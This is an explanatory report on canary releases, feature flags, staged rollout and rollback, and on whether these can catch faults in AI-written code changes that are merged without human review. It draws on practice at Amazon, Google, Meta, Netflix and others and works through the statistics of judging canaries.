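# Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollout as correction for AI-written changes after merge

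## How a merged change reaches users, and the case for correcting it there

Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollout let operators of online services limit the damage from faulty software changes. The operator releases a change to a few machines or users first, compares measurements such as error rates with those of the old version, and reverses the change if the new version does worse. These methods are older than AI coding tools. The photo-sharing site Flickr described switching features on and off in running code in 2009, and *With AI, The Proof Is in Production* (2026), from Harness, a company that sells release software, presents the same idea as a way to handle AI-written changes.

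A newer problem is that AI agents write some of the changes. An agent-authored change is one to code or configuration that an AI agent mainly wrote, whether or not a person reviewed it. It enters a team's shared codebase at the merge, when the team accepts the proposed change, or pull request (PR). Usually a colleague reads the change before the merge, which is called code review, but some teams now do without it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. People on that team may review changes but need not, and the agents often merge their own work. At the web-hosting company Vercel, an agent approves the changes it rates as low-risk, while high-risk ones still wait for a person. Vercel gives the result in the title of *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (a monorepo is one repository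 that holds many projects).

### From merge to the last user

Amazon has published an unusually full account of what happens after a change is merged. The engineer Clare Liguori wrote it in 2020, and AWS (2021), the company's cloud division, reprinted it in comments to the US standards agency NIST. It describes the pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that carries a merged change to production, the live service that customers use. To see what each step can stop, suppose that an agent rewrites the code that saves delivery addresses for an online shop, and that the new code fails for customers whose names contain an apostrophe. The apostrophe comes from *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, a Google guide by Hilton (2017), which uses it to illustrate faults that affect only a small share of requests.

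At merge, Amazon requires a member of the team that owns the service to approve the change, and the pipeline blocks any change without that approval. The review goes beyond correctness, and a sample checklist includes whether existing monitoring covers the change and whether the team could easily roll it back. Once the change is merged, no developer needs to look at it again, and Liguori writes that she usually forgets about hers and starts on the next task.

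The pipeline then builds the software, turning source code into a package that machines can run, and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of code against simulated versions of the services around them. A compile error or a failed test stops the change here. The apostrophe fault gets through unless somebody thought to test a name with an apostrophe, and an agent that overlooked such names in the code may well overlook them in the tests. For this reason, Google's reliability engineers insist that separate agents write the code and the tests, according to *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues.

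The change then goes to test environments, which are copies of the service without customers. Amazon typically has several, and the last, called gamma, imitates production as closely as possible, including its alarms. Integration tests call the service's real interfaces with valid and invalid inputs, and some teams add a short load test. In gamma, the pipeline also runs the new version on a single machine alongside the old version for half an hour to an hour. This can expose faults that testing the new version alone would miss, such as new code that saves data in a format the old code cannot read.

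In production, Amazon's pipeline again starts with one machine, the "one box", which typically serves at most ten percent of the requests in its region. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The part that receives the change, here the one box, is the canary, and the rest, which still runs the old version, is the control. If failures or response times on the one box cross a threshold, the pipeline rolls back to the earlier version. The rollback has often started before the on-call engineer begins working on the problem.

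If no alarm goes off, the change spreads by staged rollout, reaching growing shares of machines, regions or users with a check between stages. In Liguori's example, the change goes first to a region with little traffic, then to a busy one where customers are likely to exercise all of the new code, then to three regions together, then to as many as twelve, and finally to the rest. Within a region, the pipeline typically updates no more than a third of the machines at a time. Each stage also has a bake time, when the pipeline monitors the alarms before the change goes any further. A typical pipeline waits at least one hour after a one-box stage, twelve hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later wave, so a change takes four or five business days to reach every region. Some teams also require a minimum number of requests, because they can't tell whether saving an address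 still works if nobody has saved one during the bake time. If an alarm goes off during the bake time, the pipeline reverses the deployment, and it won't start the next deployment while an alarm is already ringing.

Real customers first encounter the apostrophe fault at this stage. How far it spreads through the rollout depends on how many people with apostrophes in their names use the software during the bake period, and on how many failures it takes to trigger the alarms.

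A new change can start its rollout before earlier ones have finished. In InfoQ's *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, Liguori said that the production phase might consist of a hundred separate deployments, with a hundred changes moving through them at once. Smaller companies have simpler arrangements. At ResortPass, merged code waits for the next 11 a.m. weekday deployment, which sends every service's latest code to a test environment. Production receives only code that has been there for at least twenty-four hours.

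### Deploying, releasing and undoing

Amazon's one-box stage limits exposure by limiting how many machines run the new version. A team can also limit exposure inside the program, and for this engineers distinguish deploying code, which means installing it on servers, from releasing it, which means making its behaviour available to users.

A feature flag makes the separation possible by turning a behaviour in running code on or off, for some or all users, without a new deploy. The shop could deploy its new address code with the flag off, so that every server has the code but no customer uses it, and then turn it on for employees, for one percent of customers, for five percent and so on. If addresses fail to save, the team can turn the flag off again without a rollback, as AWS points out in its guidance to customers. A flag kept in place for turning a behaviour off in an emergency is called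 a kill switch.

The remaining option is to fix forward, which means repairing the fault with a further change while the faulty version stays in service. Hilton advises against this as a first response. Engineers who write a patch while customers are seeing errors tend to make new mistakes, and the patch moves the service further from its last known good state. Hilton says Google's practice was to roll back first and investigate afterwards, without blaming anyone for requesting the rollback.

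Several other release methods resemble canarying. In a blue/green deployment, the operator keeps two complete copies of the service and switches traffic from the old to the new. Switching back is easy, but all users usually move together, so the operator can only compare results before and after the switch. An operator can also copy real traffic to the new version and discard its responses, so that users never encounter its faults. Engineers call this teeing or shadow deployment, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists it among the ways to try out AI models before a canary. A product A/B test shows different variants to different users to learn which does better, whereas a staged rollout checks whether a change the team already wants does harm. In *Safe Velocity*, Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) treat such experiments and phased rollouts as distinct approaches,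 but the methods overlap. Uber uses treatment and control groups in its rollouts, as in an experiment, and compares system health between them.

### Why teams keep testing after the tests

This effort is justified because tests before production cannot settle whether a change is safe. A test environment differs from production in its data, load and users, and nobody writes tests for situations nobody has imagined. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, wrote on Marc's Blog (2022) that the world is weirder than even the most ambitious testing programme, so new software will contain new flaws however safe deployment becomes.

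Outage records support the same conclusion. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of postmortems, the reports that engineers write after an outage, from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37 percent of the outages and new configuration triggered 31 percent. The next most common trigger, a change in user behavior, accounted for 9 percent. Xue and Chen report that changes introduced about 54 percent of faults at the Chinese search company Baidu. These figures come from large companies and predate coding agents. A trigger also differs from an underlying cause, since a release may set off a fault that was already there. Still, if most outages begin when somebody changes something, it makes sense to watch for problems as each change is released.

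A team that wants no outages could stop making changes, but it would also give up bug fixes and security patches. Google's way of settling how much risk to accept is the service level objective, a reliability target such as 99.9 percent of requests answered correctly over thirty days. The failure that the target permits over the period is the error budget. The budget gives a measure of what a canary saves. To a first approximation,

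failed requests = traffic per hour × share exposed × failure rate × hours until reversal.

A shop that receives 100 million requests, spread evenly over thirty days, and has a 99.9 percent success target has an error budget of 100,000 failed requests. Google's worked example is a release that fails 20 percent of the requests it receives. Installed everywhere, it would use up the shop's budget in 3.6 hours. In a canary with 5 percent of the traffic, the failure rate across the whole service is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent, and the budget lasts three days. If the canary receives only 1 percent of the traffic, the budget lasts fifteen days.

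Google calls the model very simple. It assumes that a team notices and reverses a fault about as quickly in a small canary as in a full deployment. It also counts only unavailability, so it leaves out incidents such as data leaks, which may do serious and permanent harm to each person exposed.

### The case for relying on correction, and its four premises

This arithmetic supports the argument that a team that can no longer read every agent-written change closely may still be safe, provided that it releases changes gradually and can take them back. A fault caught at 1 percent exposure does little harm, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and production is the most realistic test of a change. Review was not the only safeguard even when people wrote and read nearly all the code. In 2017, Google's engineers already assumed that every new release might contain a bug.

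Engineering teams make this case from their own experience. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen report that bad deployments once triggered well over 75 percent of outages at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders. The company now sends more than 80 percent of its service releases through a canary, which blocked more than 1,100 releases as bad in the third quarter of 2025. Dauginis and Chen had seen no fall in code quality from AI, which they credit to careful human inspection. They want canaries in place for when companies need something lighter than that inspection. Lopopolo goes further, arguing that where agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low throughput. His example is an internal beta with hundreds of users inside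 OpenAI and some outside testers.

Companies that sell release tools make the case for correcting changes after merge more strongly. Harness argues that reviewers no longer have to predict every effect of a change from its text, because the release system can measure the effects. Spotify, which sells its own feature-flag product, says a bug leads to a few hundred support tickets if it reaches 1 percent of users and a crisis if it reaches all of them. Vercel argues that safety cannot depend on an agent being right every time, and that what matters is how much harm a mistake does. It applied that standard to an experiment with unreviewed merges in one of its repositories. It would have ended the experiment if the share of changes reverted had risen above 5.1 percent, three times the usual rate, or if rollbacks had risen above 7.2 a week. Neither happened, and the policy became the default for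 that repository.

The argument depends on four premises, and each has its doubters.

*Coverage* is the premise that every risky change reaches users gradually. Amazon says it sends configuration and flag settings through pipelines with the same safeguards as code. But *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's survey of recent outages at large cloud companies, finds that most of the triggers came from outside the code pipeline. They included a database permission, a customer's settings and a race between two automatic processes.

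*Visibility* is the premise that harm shows up in some measurement while exposure is still small. Spotify believes most regressions appear within hours. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, points to the Outlook and Teams outage of November 2026, which Microsoft traced to a bug that had been in production worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft said AI agents had no part in it. Woodruff worries that the old practices of design, review and testing let such a bug through, and that teams are now loosening them.

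*Throughput* is the premise that teams can judge changes as fast as they arrive and trace harm to one of them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues accept that line-by-line review won't keep up with a several-fold rise in code, but they expect ordinary canaries and bake times to become bottlenecks too, and want to replace them with faster automated checks. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses a problem with tracing in Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025). When a team exposes a change to 1 percent of traffic, then 5, then 10, and misses the fault along the way, errors rise gradually instead of jumping at a recognisable moment. This makes it harder for engineers looking at their graphs later to connect the errors with that rollout, especially if several others were expanding at the same time.

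*Reversal* is the premise that once a team finds a problem, it can undo it in time. A rollback restores the old program, but as paddo observes, it does not recall emails or return money that has moved, and turning off a flag does not help if the old code needs a deleted database column. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that rollback becomes harder as the pace of work increases. If dozens of other changes have gone in since the bad one, returning to the last good version may also remove a security patch. In that case they recommend using flags and fixing forward, which means patching the current version, with AI-written fixes. Hilton had warned against fixing forward when people wrote the patches.

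## How a canary release is judged

To judge a canary, a team must decide whether a difference between the canary and the control comes from the change or from chance. This is hard because a canary is small by design, and small samples are noisy.

### From splitting traffic to a decision

In the earlier example of an online shop with 100 million requests a month and new code for saving addresses, the team first chooses how much traffic the new code will receive and for how long. Google recommends a canary large and long enough to represent the full deployment. A handful of requests reveals little about a service that handles many kinds of request. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary in the middle of the night may miss them. The frequency of releases also limits how long a canary can run. A team that releases weekly can run one for days, but a team that releases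 twenty times a day needs much shorter canaries because Google strongly advises against running several at once.

The simplest way to split traffic is by machine. At first, if three machines ran a service, CloudKitchens added one with the new version and one more with the old, which gave the new version a fifth of the traffic. Dauginis and Chen thought this exposed too many customers. At 1,000 orders a minute, even a 5 percent canary could affect 150 customers if the rollback took three minutes. CloudKitchens now sets the share in its load balancer, the software that distributes requests among machines, so the share no longer depends on how many machines a service has. For canary releases of its viewing apps, Netflix assigns users at random to the old or new version. Random assignment lets Netflix attribute a difference to the software rather than to the people who received it.

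The monitoring system must record measurements separately for canary and control. Google's faulty release fails 20 percent of its requests, but in a 5 percent canary it adds only about 1 percentage point to the error rate of the whole service. An alarm on that overall rate may not distinguish the increase from other sources of error. When engineers break the same data down by version, they see a 20 percent error rate on the canary and almost no errors on the control.

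Google recommends judging a canary by measurements that cover no more time than the canary itself. Suppose a canary runs for thirty minutes, but the team judges it by the number of errors in the past hour. A burst of errors in the half hour before the canary started can then make a healthy release fail.

After the comparison, the pipeline advances the release, pauses it or rolls it back. CloudKitchens rolls back soon after an important check fails, but waits for a longer analysis before it advances. It grades its checks by how much engineers trust them. A failed "critical" check triggers an immediate rollback, a failed "warn" check pages the responsible engineer, who decides what to do, and a failed "debug" check is only logged, so that engineers can assess whether the check is useful. At Meta, most production pipelines roll back after a failure, while some pause and call the on-call engineer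 (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*).

A team can also repeat the comparison with a larger canary. Google suggests starting with a small stage and judging it only by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. A larger stage can then include measurements that need more data.

### How much traffic a verdict needs

If 0.1 percent of the shop's requests normally fail, the team should expect about 10 failures in 10,000 canary requests. The number varies by chance, and for rare, independent failures its standard deviation is about the square root of the expected number, here √10, or about 3.2. If the new version doubles the failure rate, the canary will have about 20 failures, more than three standard deviations above normal. A version with the normal failure rate would produce 20 or more in only about one in 300 canaries.

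With 1,000 requests, the team should expect 1 failure from a healthy version and 2 from the faulty one. But a healthy version produces 2 or more failures about a quarter of the time, so the team learns almost nothing from seeing 2 failures rather than 1.

The shop receives about 139,000 requests an hour. A 5 percent canary therefore takes almost an hour and a half to collect 10,000 requests, and a 1 percent canary takes more than seven hours. A version that fails a fifth of its requests is much easier to detect, since at 5 percent of traffic it produces about 23 failures in the first minute.

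The earlier estimate of how much error budget a canary saves assumed that a team notices a fault equally fast in a canary of any size. That is roughly true for a severe fault, because the delay comes mostly from collecting measurements and starting the rollback. For a mild fault, the delay comes from waiting for enough requests to detect it. Cutting the canary from 5 percent to 1 percent of traffic makes that wait five times as long, so about the same number of requests reach the faulty version before the team can tell. A fault that needs a very rare condition may cause no failures in the canary.

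The calculation also treats the normal failure rate as known. That is reasonable if the control is the other 95 percent of the traffic, which supplies 190,000 requests for every 10,000 in the canary. But many teams use a control as small as the canary, and then chance affects the control's count as much as the canary's. Suppose the canary has 20 failures and an equally large control has 10. If the versions were equally good, each of the 30 failures would be as likely to fall in one group as in the other. A fair coin lands heads at least 20 times out of 30 about 5 percent of the time, so the doubling that seemed conclusive when the normal rate was treated as known is only suggestive here.

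### Which measurements to compare

Google advises teams to rank their measurements by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and to use only the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". The measurements behind the team's service level objectives are a good place to start. For a website, these are usually the share of requests that succeed and the time requests take. Processor use is less suitable because it can rise without affecting any user.

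Even error counts can be hard to interpret. A server returns the code 404 when it cannot find a page. This may happen because the new version has stopped serving the page, or because somebody posted a broken link on a popular forum. Google suggests leaving such codes out of the comparison and testing the canary with requests for a page that should exist.

The limit is a dozen measurements partly because somebody must define acceptable behaviour for each one and revisit the definition as the service changes. A definition can be strict enough to block good releases or loose enough to let bad ones through. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of 12 independent checks has a 2 percent chance of failing on a healthy release, about 22 percent of healthy releases will fail at least one, compared with about 87 percent if there are 100 such checks.

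*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's shared system for judging canaries and reports that measurements only weakly related to health gave poor results. Some teams had done the analysis to justify using many measurements, but teams that had not done so got much better results from a few good ones, which were "surprisingly rare". A service level objective often covers a whole service, so one component can misbehave badly without much effect on the service-wide measurement. Each component therefore needs its own measurements.

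Few teams put this much thought into their checks. Meta starts every service with a default set that covers processor and memory use, crashes and errors, and lets the owners add more. Most owners never changed the defaults, so KL and colleagues found that improving them helped more overall than helping individual owners write better checks. They also describe how checks go out of date when a service gains new dependencies or new kinds of error and its owners have moved on to other work. If agents change services faster, thresholds will presumably go out of date sooner.

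A fault can also remove the data that would have exposed it. Dauginis and Chen give the example of a release that deletes an endpoint, an address where a program accepts one kind of request. The canary then has no measurements for that endpoint to compare with the control's, and the system can't determine whether the deletion was intentional. CloudKitchens therefore also tracks its most important operations from start to finish across services, and compares how many complete, how often they succeed and how long they take. For the shop, the number of saved addresses would fall if the new version lost its "save" button, even though no request had failed.

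### Keeping the two groups comparable

A control that runs alongside the canary goes through the same hours and surges in traffic. A team without a separate control might instead compare the service before and after the release. Google calls this risky because time is one of the biggest causes of change in measurements. After a Monday release, for instance, the team would be comparing a weekend with a working day.

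The machines already in production are also an imperfect control. Their caches, which hold recent results for quick reuse, have had time to fill, while a new canary's caches start empty, so the new version can look slow merely because it has just started. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for an open-source release tool, recommends starting a fresh group with the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same size and the same type and amount of traffic. Engineers often call this group the baseline. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe a typical arrangement with three machines in each group. Using a small control group makes the comparison noisier.

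Even a well-matched control usually shares databases, networks and other services with the canary. Suppose the shop's new code sends the address database a very slow query. The database may slow down for everyone, so response times rise in both groups and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore recommends checking absolute limits, such as the service level objective, as well as comparing the two groups. Meta's checks can use both. The comparison allows for daily and weekly swings in traffic without tuning, and a fixed limit can detect when both groups get worse.

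The canary and control groups can also affect each other through users and caches. If the canary answers a customer's first request differently, the customer's next request may differ too, and it may go to the control. When a team tests a new version on copies of real requests, the original request may already have put the answer in a shared cache. The new version then reads the answer from the cache and seems faster than it is.

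In some outages at CloudKitchens, a faulty release made the canary look healthier than the control. The release changed a data format, and machines running the old code had more errors because they could not read the new format. A check that rejects a release only when the canary does worse than the control would pass such a release.

A release may also harm a service that another team owns. Google's system can run two comparisons for one release, for example one between the new and old versions of a website's front end and another between the back-end machines that serve each version. Meta uses past correlations between services to identify each service's important dependencies, and runs the checks for those dependencies during the release too. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, and overlapping canaries add another source of contamination.

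### Automated judges

People can compare the canary and control groups by looking at graphs, but this is slow and they often confuse faults with noise. Google's Canary Analysis Service automates this comparison, and by 2018 it was evaluating hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The service only observes. A separate rollout tool installs the canary, specifies which machines belong to each group and when the comparison starts, and acts on the result.

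The service then runs a set of checks. Each check compares the same measurement in the canary and the control, using a statistical test that gives a pass or a fail. Each check needs at least five minutes of data, and if any check fails, the whole evaluation fails. The rollout tool receives only PASS, FAIL or, if the system could not reach a verdict, NONE. Google's developers left out a confidence score because each rollout tool would need its own rule for acting on it.

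The owner of a service can choose the test for each check. One option is Student's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation in the readings. Others are custom rules that imitate how a person would compare two graphs. If the owner doesn't choose, the system may run dozens of tests and compare the results with those from similar past releases. It ignores failures that were common in those releases, on the assumption that bad behaviour is rare.

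Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if engineers keep retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the system eventually counts the fault as normal and stops flagging it. The system also gives a new check with no history its most lenient treatment. The automatic tests work badly for measurements that are usually near zero, because a rise from one error to two is a 100 percent increase.

In 2018, Netflix and Google released Kayenta, an open-source tool for judging canary releases, for use with Spinnaker. It scores each canary from 0 to 100. A high score advances the release, a low score rolls it back, and a team can have a person review scores in between.

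Kayenta's default judge uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the readings from both groups together and measures whether the canary's tend to be higher or lower than the control's. Unlike the t-test, it does not assume that the readings follow a bell curve. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the judge estimates the typical difference between a canary reading and a control reading, with a 98 percent confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data. It flags the measurement only if the whole interval lies further from zero than a quarter of the estimated difference. If the estimated slowdown is 40 milliseconds, for example, the whole interval must lie above 10 milliseconds. The ratio between the two averages must also exceed a limit set by the owner.

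In one of Spinnaker's examples, the canary is 23 percent slower, above the owner's limit of 20 percent, but it passes because the readings vary too much for a confident judgment. A pass therefore means only that the data did not establish harm, and the canary may still be harmful.

The score is the percentage of measurements that pass, and owners can group measurements and give some groups more weight. If 11 of 12 equally weighted measurements pass, the score is 92, so one real deterioration may not stop the release. Owners can prevent this by marking a measurement as critical, so that a large enough deterioration in it sets the whole score to zero. By default, Kayenta leaves a measurement without data out of the score, and the canary fails automatically only if at least half of all measurements have no data. An owner who expects a measurement always to be present can make its absence count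 as a failure.

The judge also needs testing. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley recommend giving it a version known to be faulty, to see whether it fails that version, and running the same version in both groups, which it should always pass. They also say each measurement needs at least 50 readings per run. At one reading a minute, a canary with several runs can take hours.

CloudKitchens also began with the Mann-Whitney test, which produced the fewest false alarms of the methods it tried. It later added Fisher's exact test for proportions, such as the share of requests that fail. Fisher's test takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how likely a split this uneven would be if both versions failed equally often, much like the coin calculation above. Dauginis and Chen report that it works much better on small samples and gives useful results sooner.

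### Tests that allow repeated looks

Engineers don't want to wait hours while a faulty release reaches customers, so they check the results early and often. A conventional statistical test keeps its stated rate of false alarms only if the team uses it once, because each further check gives noise another chance to cross the threshold. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix checked results repeatedly in this way when using Kayenta.

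They measured the effect in a simulation of 100 canaries with no difference between the versions. They ran each test after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 per group, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 canaries. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, did so in 64. Their own test raised none. It is a sequential test, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below a set limit however often the team checks the results.

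Lindon and colleagues also wanted to compare more than averages. One of Netflix's main measurements is the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged while the longest delays get longer, and viewers who already wait a long time are the most likely to stop using the service.

Their test therefore works with the full distribution. For every possible delay, it calculates the share of readings in each group that were no longer than that. This gives one curve per group, and the test draws a band around each curve to allow for chance. If the bands separate at any point, the versions differ. For a single look at one group with *n* readings, and a permitted chance of error α, the band extends above and below the curve by

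√( ln(2/α) / 2n ).

For a band that holds at every look, Lindon and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Howard and Ramdas:

0.85 × √( (ln ln(e·n) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n ).

With 1,000 readings and a 5 percent chance of error, the first formula gives 4.3 percentage points and the second 8.7. The second formula lets the team look at any time, but it needs about four times as many readings to give an equally narrow band. A large fault still separates even wide bands quickly, and the team can then stop at once. For healthy releases, Lindon and colleagues add a rule that ends the canary once the data exclude any difference large enough to matter to the developer.

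In one Netflix canary, the test detected an increase in the delay after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from starting on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both are selected examples from a service with enormous traffic. Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer when events arrive slowly, as they do from a rarely used device.

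Error counts are also difficult to interpret because traffic rises and falls during the day. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, avoid this problem by considering only which group each new error comes from. If the groups are the same size and the versions are equally good, each error is as likely to come from the canary as from the control at any time of day.

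The test keeps a running score by taking the probability of the observed sequence if the versions' error rates differ, averaged over many possible differences, and dividing it by the probability of the same sequence if the rates are equal. When the rates are equal, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. That gambler has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. A team that stops the release when the score reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs.

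Suppose the first *k* errors all come from the canary. If the test gives equal weight to every possible split of errors between the groups, the score is 2ᵏ/(k + 1), which passes 100 at the eleventh error. A conventional test run only once at the same significance level would need eight errors. In a canary at a large streaming company, Lindon and Malek applied the method to successful starts instead of errors, and it took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60 percent of devices.

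Sequential tests limit the false alarms that come from checking one measurement repeatedly. A team that watches a dozen measurements has twelve chances of a false alarm, so it needs a further correction.

### What canaries have prevented

Outages that did not happen are difficult to count. Google's developers considered letting some failed canaries through to measure the damage, but too many other factors affect an outage's severity. Instead, they studied postmortems of large outages for cases that the Canary Analysis Service could have stopped but didn't, and usually added the missing feature. Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the service had probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem. They add that groups at Google without it had noticeably more postmortems, though those groups may also have been less careful in other ways.

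Around the time of Kayenta's launch in 2018, the navigation company Waze estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those users noticed. Davidovich and Chamley report the figure without explaining how Waze reached it. Its canary pipeline was still in testing, and a person confirmed each of the judge's results. The estimate is best read as an early expectation from engineers who knew the service well.

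The results from CloudKitchens are newer and come from actual releases. Dauginis and Chen report 1,100 blocked releases in the third quarter of 2025. Canaries caught 82 percent more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases grew by 28 percent, so catches per release rose by about 42 percent. They credit improvements to the system, including the new statistical test and the end-to-end checks, but the rise could also come partly from more faulty releases, and it is impossible to tell from a count of catches alone. The company tracks false alarms and missed faults, using human labels for a random sample of releases and a language model for the rest, but the article gives no rates for either.

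Meta reports that a programme to improve its checks cut the false alarm rate from 12.1 to 2.7 percent in a year. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures by hand and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. One of the programme's tools lets the owner of a check run a proposed new version on thirty days of past measurements to see which real faults and false alarms it would have flagged.

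False alarms matter for safety because engineers stop investigating checks that are usually wrong. At Google, users sometimes disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version. But KL and colleagues warn that a team can reduce false alarms by loosening its thresholds so far that real faults get through. They give no matching figure for the faults that Meta's checks missed.

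## Feature flags, rollback and what they can undo

When a canary fails, the team has to undo the change. If the change is behind a feature flag, that can be as simple as changing one setting. Other changes are harder to undo, and a few can't be undone at all.

### How a percentage flag chooses users

A feature flag is a condition in the code. Before the online shop from the earlier examples saves an address, its program checks whether the flag "new-address-code" is on for that customer, then runs the new code or the old. The setting is stored outside the program, so the team can change it without a deploy.

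To turn the flag on for 5 percent of customers, the shop needs a rule that picks the same customers every time. If the program drew a random number at each request, somebody could save an address with the new code and meet the old code on the next page. Flag systems instead use a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. CraftQuest's *Percentage Rollouts*, the documentation for a flag plug-in, gives a formula that amounts to this:

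bucket = hash(user ID + ":" + flag name) mod 100

"Mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100, so the bucket is a number from 0 to 99. The flag is on for every customer whose bucket is below the flag's percentage. If a customer's hash is 2,871,640,317, the bucket is 17. This customer keeps the old code when the flag is at 5 or 10 percent and gets the new code when the flag reaches 25 percent. Servers don't need a list of the selected customers, because every server calculates the same answer.

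Raising the percentage therefore adds users without removing any, and lowering it removes those with the highest numbers. *Stickiness*, a documentation page for another flag system, Unleash, notes that returning to an earlier percentage brings back the same users. If a team turns a flag off at 25 percent, repairs the code and goes back to 25 percent, it will expose the same customers who met the fault. This helps the team check the repair, but a second failure would affect the same people. The team can reshuffle all users by changing the text that Unleash hashes with the user ID. The documentation also warns that if the program supplies neither a user ID nor a session ID, the flag's result is random and may change between requests.

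The formula includes the flag name so that each flag gets its own selection of users. Without it, customers in buckets 0 to 4 would be the first to receive every new feature. They would also receive these features together, making it hard to tell which one had caused a problem. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* gives this as the reason for keeping the buckets of different flags independent.

A team can also choose users by their characteristics, which is called targeting. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the first rule turns a new checkout on for all customers with an enterprise plan, and the second turns it on for 25 percent of everyone else. The system applies the rules in order, so a broad rule placed too early can stop a later one from reaching its users. The team also has to decide what to hash. If several employees of one company share an address book at the shop, hashing the account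 ID gives them all the same version, while hashing their user IDs might give them different versions.

With a feature flag, every machine may run the same version whether the change is on or off, so breaking measurements down by version, which exposes a faulty canary, won't show whether the flagged change is at fault. The monitoring also has to record whether the flag was on. *Engineering Reliable Mobile Applications* (Chen, Patnala and colleagues, 2019), a report by Google engineers, recommends this for measurements that phones send back.

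### Why a kill switch has to come first

O'Reilly's *Deploy*, a chapter on release practice, argues that controlling who sees a feature lowers the stakes of each deploy, so testing can be less intensive. This holds only for behaviour that is entirely behind the flag. If an agent adds the new address code behind a flag but also edits a function that the old code uses, that edit reaches every customer on deployment, and turning the flag off does not undo it.

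A kill switch must also exist before the emergency, because, as paddo observes, adding one during an outage requires the deploy the team was hoping to avoid. Google Cloud had this problem in June 2025, when the code behind a large outage had no flag. An agent can easily add a flag to every risky change, but somebody still has to decide which changes are risky before seeing them fail.

A flag also doesn't help if turning it off causes a new fault. Chen and colleagues recommend testing that the flag can be turned off again without breaking the program, and doing so before turning it on for anyone.

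### Four ways to take a change back

A team can undo a change in four ways: turn off its flag, roll back to the earlier version, revert the change in the source code and deploy again, or fix forward. A revert is a new change that removes what an earlier change added and restores what it deleted.

| Method | Speed | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag off | Usually the fastest | The behaviour behind the flag | The old code path may no longer work |
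| Rollback | Immediate if the old version is still running, otherwise one deployment | Everything released since the old version | Later fixes disappear, and old code may not be able to read new data |
| Revert and redeploy | A full build, test and rollout | One change | Later changes may depend on it |
| Fix forward | The same, plus the time to write a fix | Only the fault, if the fix is right | The fix may contain a new fault |

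The code-hosting company GitLab publishes its internal instructions in *Deployments*, which tells engineers to look for a feature flag to turn off before considering a rollback. A rollback deploys a package that has already run in production, so GitLab can spend less time testing it. But a package may include several hundred changes, and the rollback removes them all. It also blocks further deployments until a repair is ready. For these reasons, only release managers may start a rollback, and normally only for the two most serious classes of incident.

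A rollback gives developers time to deal with a fault but leaves it in the source code, so the next ordinary deployment would bring it back. GitLab's *Rollback a deployment* therefore ends with a request to the developers to revert or fix the change.

How long a rollback takes depends mostly on whether the old version is still running. In a blue/green deployment it is, so one action sends users back to it. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* contrasts this with redeploying the old version, which takes time during an incident. The faster rollback is available only while the operator pays to keep the old version running.

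A revert or a new fix has to go through the whole pipeline. GitLab's *Decouple the post-deploy migration execution from patch releases*, a 2026 proposal, estimates that preparing and deploying a fix takes at least six hours, and longer if the shared code is already failing its tests. An agent may write the fix in minutes, but the builds, tests and canary stages take as long as before. A team could skip some of them to save time, but the emergency patch would then get less checking than ordinary code.

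Customers told the workplace messaging company Slack that interruptions became more disruptive after about ten minutes. Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes the company's 2023 targets for its most important services, which were to detect and repair a bad deployment within ten minutes automatically, or within twenty by hand. Slack counted the hours in which serious incidents triggered by its own changes affected customers. By January 2025 these had fallen 90 percent from their peak in the quarter from February to April 2024. Slack saw the largest improvement after it introduced automatic rollbacks. Comparing against the worst quarter exaggerates the gain, since some fall was likely anyway, and other projects were under way. But Slack had first tried alerts followed by manual rollback, and it concluded that people were too slow.

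Slack also found that engineers hesitated to use unfamiliar rollback tools in an emergency because they feared making matters worse, so it advises using the tools often. Hilton recommends that a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks do so "just because". The team returns to the new version if the rollback works, and otherwise discovers the problem while it still has a healthy release to return to.

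### Deleted columns

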